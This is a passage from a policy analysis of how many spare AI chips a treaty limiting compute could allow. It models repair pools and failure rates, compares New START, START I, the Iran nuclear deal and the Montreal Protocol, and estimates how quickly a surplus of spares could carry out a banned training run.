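A pool that only covered the average would be too small about half the time. In a Poisson distribution the standard deviation is the square root of the mean, so a count that averages 493 typically varies by about 22 in either direction. Adding a margin of three standard deviations gives a pool of 560 chips, which would run out on fewer than one day in 500. With the same margin, the pools for the other cases in the table range from about 150 chips to about 1,940.

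*METRIC* (Sherbrooke, 1966), a stock-planning model that RAND developed for the Air Force, shows that the pool can be a fixed number. The pool is the number of parts on the shelf, on order and in repair, minus any missing from aircraft. This total stays the same if a base sends each broken part for repair at once and replaces it from stock. An operator with a pool of 560 chips might have 60 on the shelf and 500 in repair one month, and 90 and 470 the next. If more than 560 were in repair, the shelf and some sockets would be empty, but the operator would still own the same number of chips.

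### Why large fleets need a smaller share

Random variation matters less in a large fleet, as it did for standby servers. At 6% a year and a 30-day turnaround, the pool shrinks from 1.3% of a small fleet to about 0.5% of a very large one:

| Fleet | Average in repair | Pool with margin | Share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 5 | 13 | 1.3% |
| 10,000 chips | 49 | 70 | 0.70% |
| 100,000 chips | 493 | 560 | 0.56% |
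| 1,000,000 chips | 4,932 | 5,142 | 0.51% |

For 1,000 chips, three standard deviations above the average is 12, but the same protection takes 13 because the Poisson distribution is lopsided when the average is this small.

If a treaty capped everyone's spares at 0.56% of their chips, an operator with 1,000 chips could keep five spares and would have at least one empty socket more than a third of the time. If the cap were 1.3%, a country with a million chips could keep 13,000 spares, about 2.5 times what it needs.

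Three standard deviations is a generous margin. In Vatn's cost model, another spare is worth buying if the chance of needing it times the daily cost of a missing part exceeds the daily cost of owning the spare. If one missing chip idles an eight-socket server, it costs eight times as much per day as a spare, so an operator would stop buying when the chance of needing another fell to one in eight. For the example fleet, that happens at about 519 spares, with one or two sockets empty on average. The three-standard-deviation pool has only 41 more chips. In a rack where a missing chip could idle all 72, the operator would stop at about 542.

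#### Not knowing the true rate

Uncertainty about the replacement rate affects the size of the pool several times more than chance, which adds only 67 chips for the example fleet. Suppose a treaty allowed 560 chips because negotiators expected a 6% replacement rate. If the real rate were 11%, about 904 chips would be in repair and 344 sockets would be empty. If it were 3%, only 247 would be in repair, and the country would have 313 working chips it did not need.

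Sherbrooke shows that planning with a single best estimate understates shortages when the true rate is uncertain. In his example, a base has two spares and expects an average demand of one part. If that average is correct, the expected shortage is 0.104 parts. If the average is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the best estimate is still one, but the expected shortage is 0.149, over 40% higher, because shortages grow more at the higher rate than they shrink at the lower one. He therefore starts with an engineering estimate and updates it with failure records as they come in, which a treaty could also do.

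### How long repairs take

A return to Nvidia can begin only after one of its engineers has confirmed through troubleshooting that the part needs to go back. Support contracts for Nvidia's own DGX servers then provide for next-business-day delivery of a new part before the customer returns the failed one. The customer then has 10 days to ship it back.

Customers can also pay for faster service. Nvidia's *Value Add Support Services* offers replacement hardware within four hours, with some exceptions, from more than 50 service centres. Customers can also buy DGX spares to keep on site.

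Fast replacement shortens the time a socket is empty, but the chips in repair still exist. Sherbrooke's model, in which several bases share one central depot, makes the effect easy to calculate. As an invented example, suppose the operator repairs 40% of removed chips itself in five days and sends the rest to the manufacturer, which takes 45 days to repair a chip and three days to ship one back. If the manufacturer has no stock, the operator waits an average of 30.8 days (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 48). If the manufacturer always has a working chip ready, the average wait is 3.8 days (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3).

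At the middle rate, the operator of the example fleet would have to cover an average of 506 missing chips in the first case and 62 in the second. In both cases, about 444 chips are at the manufacturer. A treaty that counted only operators' storerooms would miss those chips and the working ones that the manufacturer keeps to send out in advance.

Repairs took longer on Microsoft's cluster of new accelerators, often several days according to *SIGMA*, mainly because they depended on an outside company's servicing schedule. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, a guide for companies that rent out GPUs, write that a good operator with 512 H100s has a failure about once a week. That is 2.2 failures per 1,000 servers per day, a little over half the Llama 3 rate of 3.8 but close to the 2.3 that Salpekar and colleagues report for Meta's later job on about 32,000 GPUs. Patel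 and Nishball say that restarting the server usually fixes the failure. For some faults, however, the manufacturer replaces the entire server under warranty.

#### China's repair trade

Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips in China, so independent firms do it. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, describes about a dozen such firms. One repairs up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month and charges $1,400 to $2,800 per chip. Another repairs up to 200 a month.

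A workshop that can repair 500 chips a month would just keep up with the example fleet's average failures at the middle rate, but it would have no spare capacity to clear the backlog after a bad month. Palm's theorem assumes that technicians can start on each failed chip immediately, so an operator would need a workshop with more capacity or a larger pool than the formula gives.

The larger firm also has a test room for imitating a customer's data centre, with space for 256 servers. If each server held eight chips, the room would hold 2,048 chips, more than any pool in this section's first table. A treaty should count chips in such servers as installed, because a full test room is a small training cluster.

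Unnamed industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. That would mean 20–50% of chips need repair each year, with 1.6–4.1% of the fleet in repair at any time if each repair took 30 days. These rates are probably much too high for an ordinary fleet, because repair firms see only the chips that break, and many of the chips in China have run around the clock for years without the manufacturer's support. On the Delta supercomputer, staff replaced only 0.4% of A100s a year over two and a half years. Still, the Chinese experience suggests that older chips may fail more often.

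None of these sources gives an average turnaround for an H100, so the three times in the table are assumptions. Fourteen days should be enough for a customer whose supplier sends parts in advance, and 30 days seems reasonable for an ordinary return. Sixty days allows for a busy workshop or for export paperwork, which could delay every chip sent across a border if governments restricted the trade.

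### When technicians replace the whole board

The formula counts only faulty chips, but technicians sometimes remove healthy ones with them. On an H100 server, they can replace a single GPU. Dell's instructions call for unscrewing that GPU and its heat sink from the baseboard. Lenovo's also require taking out all the power supplies, front fans and drives, pulling the GPU unit onto a lift platform and using a special jig, so a technician in a hurry might well prefer to replace the whole board, including its healthy GPUs.

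For the older A100, Dell's procedure is to remove the GPU board. In *Nvidia DGX A100 8 GPU*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, one person describes Nvidia sending a complete replacement tray and taking back the faulty one, though this is a single account. Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 Service Manual* has chapters on replacing fans, power supplies, drives and network cards, but none on GPUs, so customers presumably leave GPU replacement to Nvidia's engineers.

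If every faulty chip took its whole board out of the server for 30 days, the example fleet would have an average of about 3,950 chips in repair at the middle rate, instead of 493. About 3,450 of those chips would be in working order. With the margin, the pool would be about 4,480 chips, or 4.5% of the fleet.

The operator can avoid most of this by keeping loose chips and rebuilding each board on a bench. If rebuilding took three days, the seven healthy chips would return after that time and only the faulty one would be away for the full 30 days. On average, about 840 chips would then be outside servers. A government that granted an allowance for whole-board swaps would therefore be accommodating a slower repair method and letting the country keep several thousand working chips in storage.

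### Scattered sites, long waits and bad batches

Splitting the pool between sites raises the number of spares needed, as it did for standby servers. At the middle rate and a 30-day turnaround, the example fleet needs 560 spares in one pool, about 700 in ten pools, and about 1,300 in a hundred. Using different chip models also raises the number, since an A100 cannot fill an H100's socket. Sherbrooke's model leaves out transfers between bases because they are rare and can involve special shipping costs. A GPU is small and expensive enough to send by courier, so a single company could treat its sites as one pool, though competing companies may be less willing to share.

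The wait for new chips matters more. If the operator scraps each failed chip and orders a new one, Vatn's model still applies, with delivery time replacing repair time. With a six-month wait, chips on order average 1.5% of the fleet at the low failure rate, 3% at the middle rate and 5.5% at the high rate.

The operator would have to buy these chips in advance, but it would not normally keep them all in storage. At the middle rate, it would start with about 3,160 chips on the shelf, including the margin. After six months, about 3,000 of them would be in servers, their replacements would be on order, and about 160 would be left on the shelf. A treaty could therefore allow 3,160 at the start and reduce the allowance as the orders built up. If the allowance stayed at 3,160, a country could refill its shelves by ordering chips it did not need.

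Palm's theorem describes the long-run average, so the basic formula cannot handle the sudden rise in failures that a bad batch causes. *Palm's Theorem for Nonstationary Processes* (1981), a RAND study, extends the theorem to failure rates that change over time, such as when an air force goes from peace to war. To estimate the number of parts in repair on a given day, an analyst adds up the earlier failures, each multiplied by the chance that the part is still in the workshop.

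Suppose the owner of the example fleet must return a defective batch of 5,000 chips on top of the normal 6% a year, and every repair takes 30 days.

| Time over which the 5,000 chips come out | Most chips in repair at once |
|---|---|
| One year | 904 |
| 90 days | 2,160 |
| One day | 5,493 |

The operator can slow the removals by leaving suspect chips in their sockets until replacements arrive. It can also pay for faster repairs. *Repairable Stocking and Expediting in a Fluctuating Demand Environment* (Arts, Basten and Van Houtum, 2016) studies a stock manager who can do this when failures rise and fall. If that cut the turnaround to 15 days, the peak in the 90-day case would be 1,080 chips instead of 2,160. Temporary permission for extra spares during a confirmed recall seems better than a permanent allowance of 5,000, which would be unnecessary in almost every year.

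Operators can also catch many early failures before the chips enter their fleets. Patel and Nishball recommend running a new cluster hot for at least three to four weeks at the assembler's factory, then for two or three days after delivery. If a treaty counted chips only from delivery, chips that failed in the factory would not use up any of the country's spares, because the supplier would replace them.

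### If a treaty stops chip production

The pools have been small so far because manufacturers keep supplying replacements. A treaty that halted production of AI chips would cut off that supply, and countries would want to stock up beforehand. The *Maintainability, Availability & Operational Readiness Engineering Handbook* describes a similar problem, in which a navy ship has to load all its spares for a cruise before it leaves. The ship needs enough spares to keep its equipment working without wasting money on extras.

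If every failed chip is beyond repair, a five-year supply of spares is five times the annual replacement rate, or 15% of the fleet at the low rate, 30% at the middle rate and 55% at the high rate. For the example fleet, that is 15,000, 30,000 or 55,000 chips. Allowing for chance adds only about 520 chips to the 30,000, but a wrong estimate of the rate matters much more. A country that bought 30,000 spares would have 15,000 unused after five years at the low rate, or would run out in less than three years at the high rate.

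The number of spares needed depends heavily on what share of failed chips can be repaired. Sherbrooke cites a study of 10,965 broken Air Force parts in which only 4.1% had to be scrapped. At that rate, the example fleet would lose 1,230 chips in five years at the middle failure rate, or 1.2% of the fleet, and would otherwise need only the ordinary repair pool. Chips are probably much harder to repair than aircraft parts, because an H100's processor and memory share one package. But the Chinese firms say they can repair memory and circuit-board faults and replace broken components. If they or others could save half the failed chips, the stock for five years would fall from 30,000 to about 15,000. A government would need to know the repairable share before it negotiated a production halt, but none of the failure studies reports it.

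#### Resupply, reuse or a shrinking fleet

Under a one-for-one exchange, a factory would make a new chip only to replace one that had failed. At the middle rate, it would make about 6,000 a year for the example fleet. If replacements arrived within 30 days, the country would need the usual pool of about 560 chips. According to PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026), Nvidia stopped making the H200, a chip of the same generation as the H100, because it effectively could not sell it in China. It resumed production when sales became possible again. A country that depended on a foreign factory would worry that production could stop for political reasons, and might insist on a larger stock.

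Another option is to cannibalise old servers, using their working chips to replace failed ones elsewhere. This makes a large difference if jobs need servers with all eight chips working. After a year at the middle failure rate with no replacements, 6% of the chips in the example fleet would have failed. If the failures were spread at random, about 4,900 of the 12,500 servers (39%) would have at least one dead chip and be unusable for these jobs. Technicians could instead strip 750 servers and use the parts to keep the other 11,750 full.

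With no stockpile or new production, the fleet would still shrink. After five years, 86% of the chips would be left at the low rate, 73% at the middle rate and 56% at the high rate. The table compares the options for the example fleet at the middle rate, assuming workshops cannot repair any failed chips.

| Option | Spares at the start | New chips made in five years | Average number at work | At work after five years |
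|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years of spares on top of a 100,000-chip limit | 30,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Five years of spares inside the limit | 23,100 | 0 | 76,900 | 76,900 |
| One-for-one exchange, 30 days | 560 | 30,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Cannibalising servers as the fleet shrinks | 0 | 0 | 86,000 | 73,400 |

If the limit covered spares too, a country would get more computing from letting its fleet shrink than from keeping a stockpile, because stockpiled chips sit idle until they are needed. With 23,100 of its 100,000 chips in storage, it could keep 76,900 at work for five years. If it put all 100,000 to work and cannibalised servers as chips failed, it would average 86,000 working chips and fall below 76,900 only in the fifth year.

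The main objection to a shrinking fleet is that it would upset the balance between countries. If two countries started with 100,000 chips each, and one lost 3% a year and the other 11%, they would have about 86,000 and 56,000 after five years. A country with older chips or harder workloads might refuse a treaty on those terms. A one-for-one exchange would keep the two fleets equal by giving more replacements to the country with more failures, so it looks like the best option if the parties can accept a small monitored production line. If they cannot, they could store chips made before the halt under joint control, up to 55,000 per 100,000, and release them only in exchange for failed ones.

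## How earlier treaties limited spares

Governments have negotiated allowances for spares before, including spare missiles, uranium centrifuges and refrigerant for old air conditioners. Most of these allowances were far larger, as a share of the equipment in use, than the 0.56% that covers the example fleet's chips in repair and on the shelf.

### New START's margin of 100

The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010 to limit their long-range nuclear weapons. Article II of the *New START Treaty* allowed each country:

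- 700 deployed land-based missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers, with each bomber counting as one
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not

A launcher is a silo, truck or submarine tube that can fire a missile, and it counts as deployed when it contains one. A country with 700 deployed missiles and bombers could keep another 100 empty launchers and idle bombers, equal to 14% of the deployed number.

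New START capped deployed missiles and bombers at 700, and deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers together at 800. FAS (2010), a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, describes this as a limit of 100 non-deployed launchers and bombers, but that is true only for a country with 700 deployed. Russia had 498 deployed in early 2014, according to FAS's *The Aftermath*, so the 800 ceiling would have left room for 302 in reserve, or 61% of its deployed force.

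The two sides added the 800 ceiling during the negotiations, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. It was meant to prevent "breakout", in which a country that leaves or breaks a treaty quickly puts its reserves into service. The ceiling also had to leave room for maintenance. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), a State Department fact sheet, says the United States expected to have up to two Trident submarines in long overhauls at any time. Their empty tubes still counted towards the 800, as did silos whose missiles were out for maintenance.

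The United States planned to cut each submarine from 24 missile tubes to 20, so two submarines in overhaul would take up 40 of the 100 places. It also has 50 empty silos that it could refill with missiles. Together these take up 90 places, so the margin that officials justified by maintenance also had room for a reserve.

#### Why stored missiles had no ceiling

New START did not limit the number of missiles outside launchers. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) gives several reasons. A stored missile needs a launcher, and the treaty's ceiling of 800 launchers and bombers already limited how many missiles Russia could add quickly. American officials also had a good count of Russia's missiles after 15 years of inspections under an earlier treaty. Russia was adding fewer than ten missiles a year, compared with the dozens the Soviet Union had built annually in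 the 1980s, and some analysts expected it to struggle to keep even 700 missiles and bombers deployed.

Each country still had to keep track of its stored missiles. It could hold them only at certain kinds of site, such as repair and storage facilities, and had to complete any move between sites within 30 days. A shared database listed every missile's serial number and location, and inspectors could check the numbers against the missiles they found. A missile at an unlisted site, or at a different site from the one listed for it, was a violation in itself, so inspectors did not have to prove that anyone intended to use it.

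Critics worried that Russia could put stored missiles on trains without breaking the limit, because the treaty's protocol defined a mobile launcher as "self-propelled", which describes a truck but not a rail car pulled by a locomotive. The Congressional Research Service thinks the treaty's broader definition of a missile launcher would have covered rail cars, and Russia had already closed its last base for such missiles. Still, the dispute shows that a country can avoid counting its stored missiles if it finds a launcher that the definition misses.

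New START's bigger gap was that it limited only the warheads on deployed missiles and bombers, while both countries kept many more in storage. FAS estimates that the United States could load weapons from storage at its bomber bases within days or weeks, while refilling the 50 empty silos would probably take several years. The treaty therefore limited the silos but not the stored weapons, which could be deployed sooner. If both countries loaded as many warheads as they could, their deployed arsenals could nearly double.

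#### After February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. Russia had suspended its participation in early 2023 and stopped exchanging data, and the United States had responded in kind. Even so, according to FAS, the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, although Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024.

Russia offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for another year, without verification, but the United States had apparently not replied when the treaty ended. In the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* reports that there is not even a tacit agreement. Any six-month deal would have run out in August. In the Russian state outlet article *Russian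 Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, Blinova (2026) writes that Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but no numerical limit seems to be in force.

### START I's limits on stored missiles

The first START treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991 and which expired in 2009, did limit some stored missiles. The limits applied to missiles for mobile launchers, which the Soviet Union had begun to deploy on trucks and trains. American officials feared that it could hide extra missiles and reload its launchers during a war, because the United States could not find and destroy them. They first proposed a ban on mobile missiles. The Soviet Union refused, so the two sides agreed on limits, which Article IV of the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* sets out:

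| Equipment for mobile missiles | Ceiling per country | Of which for trains |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles outside launchers | 250 | 125 |
| Empty launchers | 110 | 18 |

Each country could also have up to 1,100 warheads on deployed mobile missiles. If every missile carried one warhead, like the Soviet truck-mounted type, the 250 stored missiles would equal 23% of the 1,100 deployed. The train-mounted type carried ten warheads, so 110 deployed missiles would fill the whole allowance, and the 125 in storage would outnumber them. But with only 18 spare rail launchers, most of the stored rail missiles would have to wait for a deployed launcher to be free. The treaty also banned systems for reloading launchers quickly.

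Other rules kept stored missiles away from the equipment needed to use them. A base for mobile missiles could have only two spare missiles of each type in its maintenance facility, and had to store them separately from empty launchers. For each type of missile, a base with silos could keep either two spare missiles and six sets of equipment for loading them into silos, or four spare missiles and two sets. Storage and repair facilities had to be at least 100 kilometres from any base for the same type of missile.

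To check the numbers, each country could monitor the other's assembly plant for mobile missiles. A fence surrounded the plant, and every vehicle large enough to carry an item limited by the treaty had to leave through one gate with scales and other measuring devices. The two countries recorded the missiles' serial numbers, told each other about movements between sites, and followed set procedures for destroying missiles they withdrew. The Congressional Research Service judges that the limits restricted the size of a possible breakout but did not remove the risk of one.

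#### Counting a missile under repair

A missile removed for maintenance raises the same problem as a chip removed for repair. Under START I, a missile removed from its launcher still counted as inside it until another missile replaced it. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* explains that this rule prevented a country from claiming that an empty launcher should not count, and also meant that the country did not have to count the removed missile twice.

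Under the rule, some submarine missiles in a bunker counted as deployed while others stored next to them did not, and silos that had held a retired type of missile counted as deployed long after they were empty. New START therefore counted a launcher as deployed only if it contained a missile, and required a notification whenever a missile went in or out.

For chips, START I's method would keep a removed GPU on the installed count until a technician filled its socket. New START's method would move the GPU to the spares count immediately. The two methods would give almost the same totals for an operator with plenty of spares, because its sockets are rarely empty. The totals would differ more for an operator that has run out of spares.

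### Iran's store of surplus centrifuges

The closest precedent for a limit on spare chips is the limit on spare centrifuges in the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). A centrifuge spins uranium gas to concentrate the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs use. Like chips, centrifuges work in large groups and break while running.

*The Iran Nuclear Deal*, a guide to the agreement, says that before the deal Iran had nearly 18,500 IR-1 centrifuges, its basic model, and about 9,900 of them were enriching uranium. The deal limited Iran to 5,060 IR-1s for enrichment. The surplus machines went into storage monitored by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* says Iran could take machines out of storage to replace failed or damaged ones.

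Iran also had to stop making IR-1s for ten years unless the stock in storage fell below 500. It could then make enough to keep the stock at 500, about 10% of the number of machines it was allowed to use for enrichment. While the stock was above 500, each failure reduced the total number of IR-1s, so the surplus shrank without anyone having to destroy a working machine.

The 500 threshold was unlikely to matter because Iran had about 13,000 centrifuges in storage, or 2.6 spares for each one it was allowed to run. For the store to fall to 500 within ten years, about 1,250 machines a year would have had to fail, a quarter of those in use. At 6% a year, the middle case for chips, it would have taken about 41 years. Negotiators presumably accepted this because Iran already owned the machines and storing them was easier to agree on than scrapping them.

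#### What analysts inferred about breakage

Iran Watch concludes that normal losses and the April 2021 sabotage of the Natanz plant did not substantially reduce Iran's total number of IR-1 centrifuges. If "substantially" means by a tenth or more, Iran lost less than a tenth of its 18,000 machines between early 2016 and late 2021, and no more than about 6% of the 5,060 operating machines failed each year. The estimate depends on that reading, but it suggests that the failure rate was far below the 25% a year that would have used up the stored machines.

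Iran's newer centrifuge models broke much more often. Albright's *Update on Iran's Compliance with the JCPOA Nuclear Limits* (2017) reports that seven of the eight IR-8s Iran had built had broken. Many IR-6s had also broken. In both models, the weak part was a flexible carbon-fibre joint between sections of the spinning tube.

Albright argues that Iran had too many IR-8s from the start, because it could operate only one with uranium at that stage. He says the breakages accidentally brought Iran closer to compliance. The deal had an explicit spares rule for IR-1s, but Iran's research plan did not specify whether it could keep a stock of IR-6s or IR-8s. Albright therefore counted the extra machines as a violation, and he complained that the IAEA had not reported many such problems. The plan also limited Iran to "roughly 10" IR-6s in one test group, but Iran ran 13 to 15. A clear number and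 a stated allowance for spares would have avoided both arguments.

He also warned that Iran could use the high breakage rate to justify making many more machines. It could replace the broken ones within weeks, or a few months at most. Chip operators would have the same incentive if a treaty based their spares on the number of failures they reported.

#### When Iran used its stored machines

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. FDD's *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis* (2019), from a Washington think tank critical of the deal, found that Iran had taken advanced centrifuges out of storage to install them. By November 2019 Iran's enrichment capacity had reached about 6,200 separative work units (a standard measure of enrichment) a year, 36% more than the 4,550 under the deal.

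Monitoring could detect machines leaving the store, but it could not stop Iran from removing them once it had decided to exceed the limits. Reinstalling all 13,000 stored IR-1s could have added about 11,700 units a year, at the deal's average output of 0.9 units per machine. The 36% increase was therefore small compared with the increase the store made possible.

Iran's choice of advanced machines also made its stored IR-1s less important. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran’s Advanced Centrifuges* estimates the output of an IR-6 at about 5.25 units a year, compared with 0.5–1.0 for an IR-1. About 2,200 IR-6s could therefore match the output of all 13,000 stored IR-1s.

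### The Montreal Protocol's servicing allowance

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, covers chemicals, so its allowance is for materials rather than spare machines. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, damage the ozone layer. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Article 2F* required developed countries to reduce their HCFC consumption to 65% of a baseline in 2004, 25% in 2010, 10% in 2015 and zero in 2020. The baseline is a country's 1989 HCFC consumption plus 2.8% of its 1989 consumption of the older chlorofluorocarbons.

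After 2020, a country may still consume up to 0.5% of its baseline each year, and a similar allowance applies to production. Both allowances end after 2029. Ten years at the full rate would add up to 5% of one year's baseline.

The Montreal Protocol's HCFC allowance lets countries service refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment that existed on 1 January 2020, so demand should fall as those machines wear out. The allowance originally covered only this use, but a later adjustment published by UNEP added fire-protection equipment. Article 2F now also allows solvents for making rocket engines and medical sprays for burns. These last two uses don't involve servicing old equipment, which suggests how easily an exemption can expand to other users once it exists.

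Governments report their annual production and trade in these chemicals, and much of the enforcement happens under national law. From 2010 the European Union banned newly made HCFCs for servicing cooling equipment but allowed recycled gas for a time. Lawmakers then had to deal with the risk that suppliers would sell new gas as recycled. A chip treaty that allowed repaired chips but limited new ones would create the same temptation to sell new chips as repaired.

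The 0.5% is a share of a year's consumption, while a chip treaty would limit the number of chips a country owns, so the percentage should not be applied directly to a fleet of chips. For the example fleet, 0.5% of the installed chips would be 500 a year, a sixth of the 3,000 replacements at the low rate. If the owner had bought its 100,000 chips over four years, 0.5% of an average year's purchases would be 125.

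### What carries over to chips

The other treaties limited numbers of machines, so their allowances can be compared with the chip pool. The last column applies each treaty's share, calculated from the published numbers, to 100,000 chips.

| Allowance | Share of equipment in use | Same share of the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| New START, empty launchers and idle bombers | 14% | 14,300 chips |
| START I, stored mobile missiles with one warhead each | 23% | 22,700 chips |
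| Iran deal, IR-1s in storage at the start | 257% | 257,000 chips |
| Iran deal, stock below which production could resume | 10% | 9,900 chips |
| Calculated chip pool, middle rate and 30-day repairs | 0.56% | 560 chips |

A government that wanted a large allowance could cite any of the first four rows, but none of them measures how many chips need repair. Part of the difference is scale. Overhauling one submarine takes 20 launchers out of service together, nearly 3% of a force of 700. One failed H100 is 0.001% of the example fleet, and thousands of independent failures average out.

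The low value of each chip also makes counting errors less serious. A missile can carry up to ten warheads, so the nuclear treaties tracked every missile. Miscounting the example fleet by 100 chips would be an error of only 0.1%. Tracking each chip would still be possible. At the middle replacement rate, technicians would remove about 6,000 chips a year and install as many. Reporting every removal and installation, as under New START, would produce about 12,000 notices a year, or 120,000 for a fleet of a million chips. Software could handle that many if operators kept honest records.

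Accurate records matter more for chips than for missiles because chips are much easier to hide. Satellites can detect silos and bombers, and the guards at a missile plant only had to check large vehicles, but a technician can carry an H100 by hand. A rule like New START's on missiles at unlisted sites would still be useful, since one undeclared chip in a storeroom would show a violation, but inspectors would have far more places to search.

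The United States agreed to leave stored missiles unlimited under New START only after 15 years of counting them. A new chip treaty would have no such history, so START I is a better model. Negotiators wrote it when the two sides distrusted each other, and it limited both stored missiles and empty launchers. The equivalent for chips would be limits on both spare chips and empty sockets. A limit on sockets alone would be weaker than New START's limit on launchers, because a country can build servers much faster than silos or submarines and can hide them in a warehouse.

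Under earlier treaties, putting a reserve to use took days or weeks for bomber weapons and years for empty silos. A technician can put a spare chip into an empty socket in a working server within hours, but a chip with no socket would take longer to use. Storing spare chips away from empty sockets, as START I kept missiles away from launchers and loading equipment, would therefore help, although moving a crate of GPUs 100 kilometres takes only an afternoon.

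Chips also become outdated faster than weapons. New START covered the B-52H, a bomber the United States stopped building in 1962, so an idle bomber can remain useful for decades. Stored H100s, like Iran's IR-1 centrifuges, lose value with each new generation. An old reserve would therefore become less dangerous while factories kept improving their chips, but a treaty that halted production would stop the improvement, and the stored H100s would keep their value. If an allowance counted only the number of chips, a country could also exploit it by replacing failed H100s with faster models.

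The Montreal Protocol restricts servicing to equipment that existed on a fixed date. A similar rule for chips could allow H100 replacements only for H100 servers already in use when the treaty began. The allowance would shrink as operators retired those servers, and it would end on a fixed date even if a few were still running.

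## How large an allowance becomes a hidden reserve

An allowance for spares hides a usable reserve only if the pool is larger than repairs require, the country can put the extra chips to work before inspectors notice, and those chips can do something the treaty forbids. A store of 40,000 surplus chips is much less dangerous if installing them would take a year than if it would take a week.

This section's calculations use a national fleet of a million H100s, because a treaty would bind countries. A fleet of that size is realistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the computing capacity of 660,000 H100s into China, roughly a third of the country's total. China's total would then be equivalent to about two million H100s.

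### Chips beyond what repairs need

At the middle replacement rate and with 30-day repairs, a fleet of a million chips needs about 5,140 chips in repair and on the shelf, or 0.5%. At the high rate and with 60-day repairs, it needs about 18,500, or 1.85%. An allowance of 2% is therefore more than ordinary repairs would require, even in the second case. New START's 14% margin would be 27 times the middle estimate.

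Most of the chips in an honest pool are in repair, and only about 210 of the 5,140 would work on an average day. If chips actually failed at 3% a year, nearly 2,700 of them would work, but an inspector who only counted chips would find 5,140 in both cases.

### What a spare pool could compute

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. An H100 can do up to 989 trillion operations a second (989 teraflops) at 16-bit precision, a common number format in AI. Training runs reach only part of that speed. At an assumed 40%, one chip does about 3.4 × 10^19 (3.4e19) operations a day.

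The table gives the time that pools of different sizes would need for three training runs. The smallest run is 1e24 operations, the limit above which Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would ban training. The 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3 would do about 3e25 operations in 54 days at 40% of peak performance, somewhat more than the middle run. The largest run is 25 times the middle one.

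| Share of a million chips | Chips | 1e24 operations | 2e25 operations | 5e26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 5.9 days | 117 days | 8 years |
| 2% | 20,000 | 1.5 days | 29 days | 2 years |
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.6 days | 12 days | 290 days |
| 14% | 140,000 | 0.2 days | 4 days | 105 days |

These times assume that every chip in the pool works, as it would if a country filled its allowance with good chips. They could also be too long. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a commentary on a model treaty from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. Each chip would then do 2.5 times as many operations as in the estimates above, and the 5% pool would finish the largest run in about 117 days.

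The size of the spares pool a treaty can tolerate depends on the size of the training run it bans. To complete a run in 90 days, a country would need about 325 chips for 1e24 operations, 6,500 for 2e25 and 162,500 for 5e26. A treaty meant to prevent only the largest of these runs could tolerate a 14% pool for three months. A treaty that banned runs above 1e24 could not make the pool small enough, because repairs alone need about 16 times as many chips as a run of that size. It would have to rely on inspectors watching the chips.

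Scher and colleagues also propose a lower limit, 1e23 operations, for post-training (further training of an existing model). A pool of 5,000 working chips would pass that limit in 14 hours. This may be the more realistic violation, because a country that broke a treaty would probably already have models to improve.

#### Why a country's percentage is different from a company's

The same percentage allowance can be harmless for a company and dangerous for a country, because the computation a training run needs doesn't depend on how many chips its owner has. A company with 1,000 H100s and a 5% allowance could store 50 chips, which would take 1.6 years to do 1e24 operations. A country with a million H100s could store 50,000, which would take 14 hours. A government could also get 50,000 chips by collecting the spares of a thousand such companies.

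Small fleets need to keep a larger percentage of their chips as spares for repairs than large fleets do. If a treaty allowed everyone the 1.3% that suits a 1,000-chip operator, a country with 1 million chips could store 13,000 spares, enough to do 2e25 operations in 45 days.

#### Newer chips and better algorithms

The table would also change with newer hardware. If a chip were three times as fast as an H100, 50,000 of them would do 5e26 operations in 98 days instead of 290. A treaty could prevent this by counting spares in H100-equivalents, the unit Scher and colleagues use. A limit of 50,000 H100-equivalents would then allow only about 16,700 of the faster chips.

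Older chips will remain a risk for some time. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* (2025), by the Washington think tank IFP, projected that Blackwell chips would have nearly twice the installed computing power of Hoppers by the end of 2025. Yet in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips such as the H100.

Better algorithms make a stored chip more useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of AI ability fall threefold each year. After three years at that pace, a model that takes 5e26 operations today would take about 1.9e25. A pool of 5,000 H100s could then train it in 108 days, instead of the eight years it would need now. The reserve would still be falling behind the newest clusters, so whether it becomes more or less dangerous depends on whether the treaty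 is meant to limit what a country can build or how far ahead it can get.

### How quickly a country could activate its spares

A complete server in storage needs only power, cooling and a network connection to run, while a loose chip also needs a socket. A treaty that allows spares as whole servers therefore allows a reserve that can be put into use faster.

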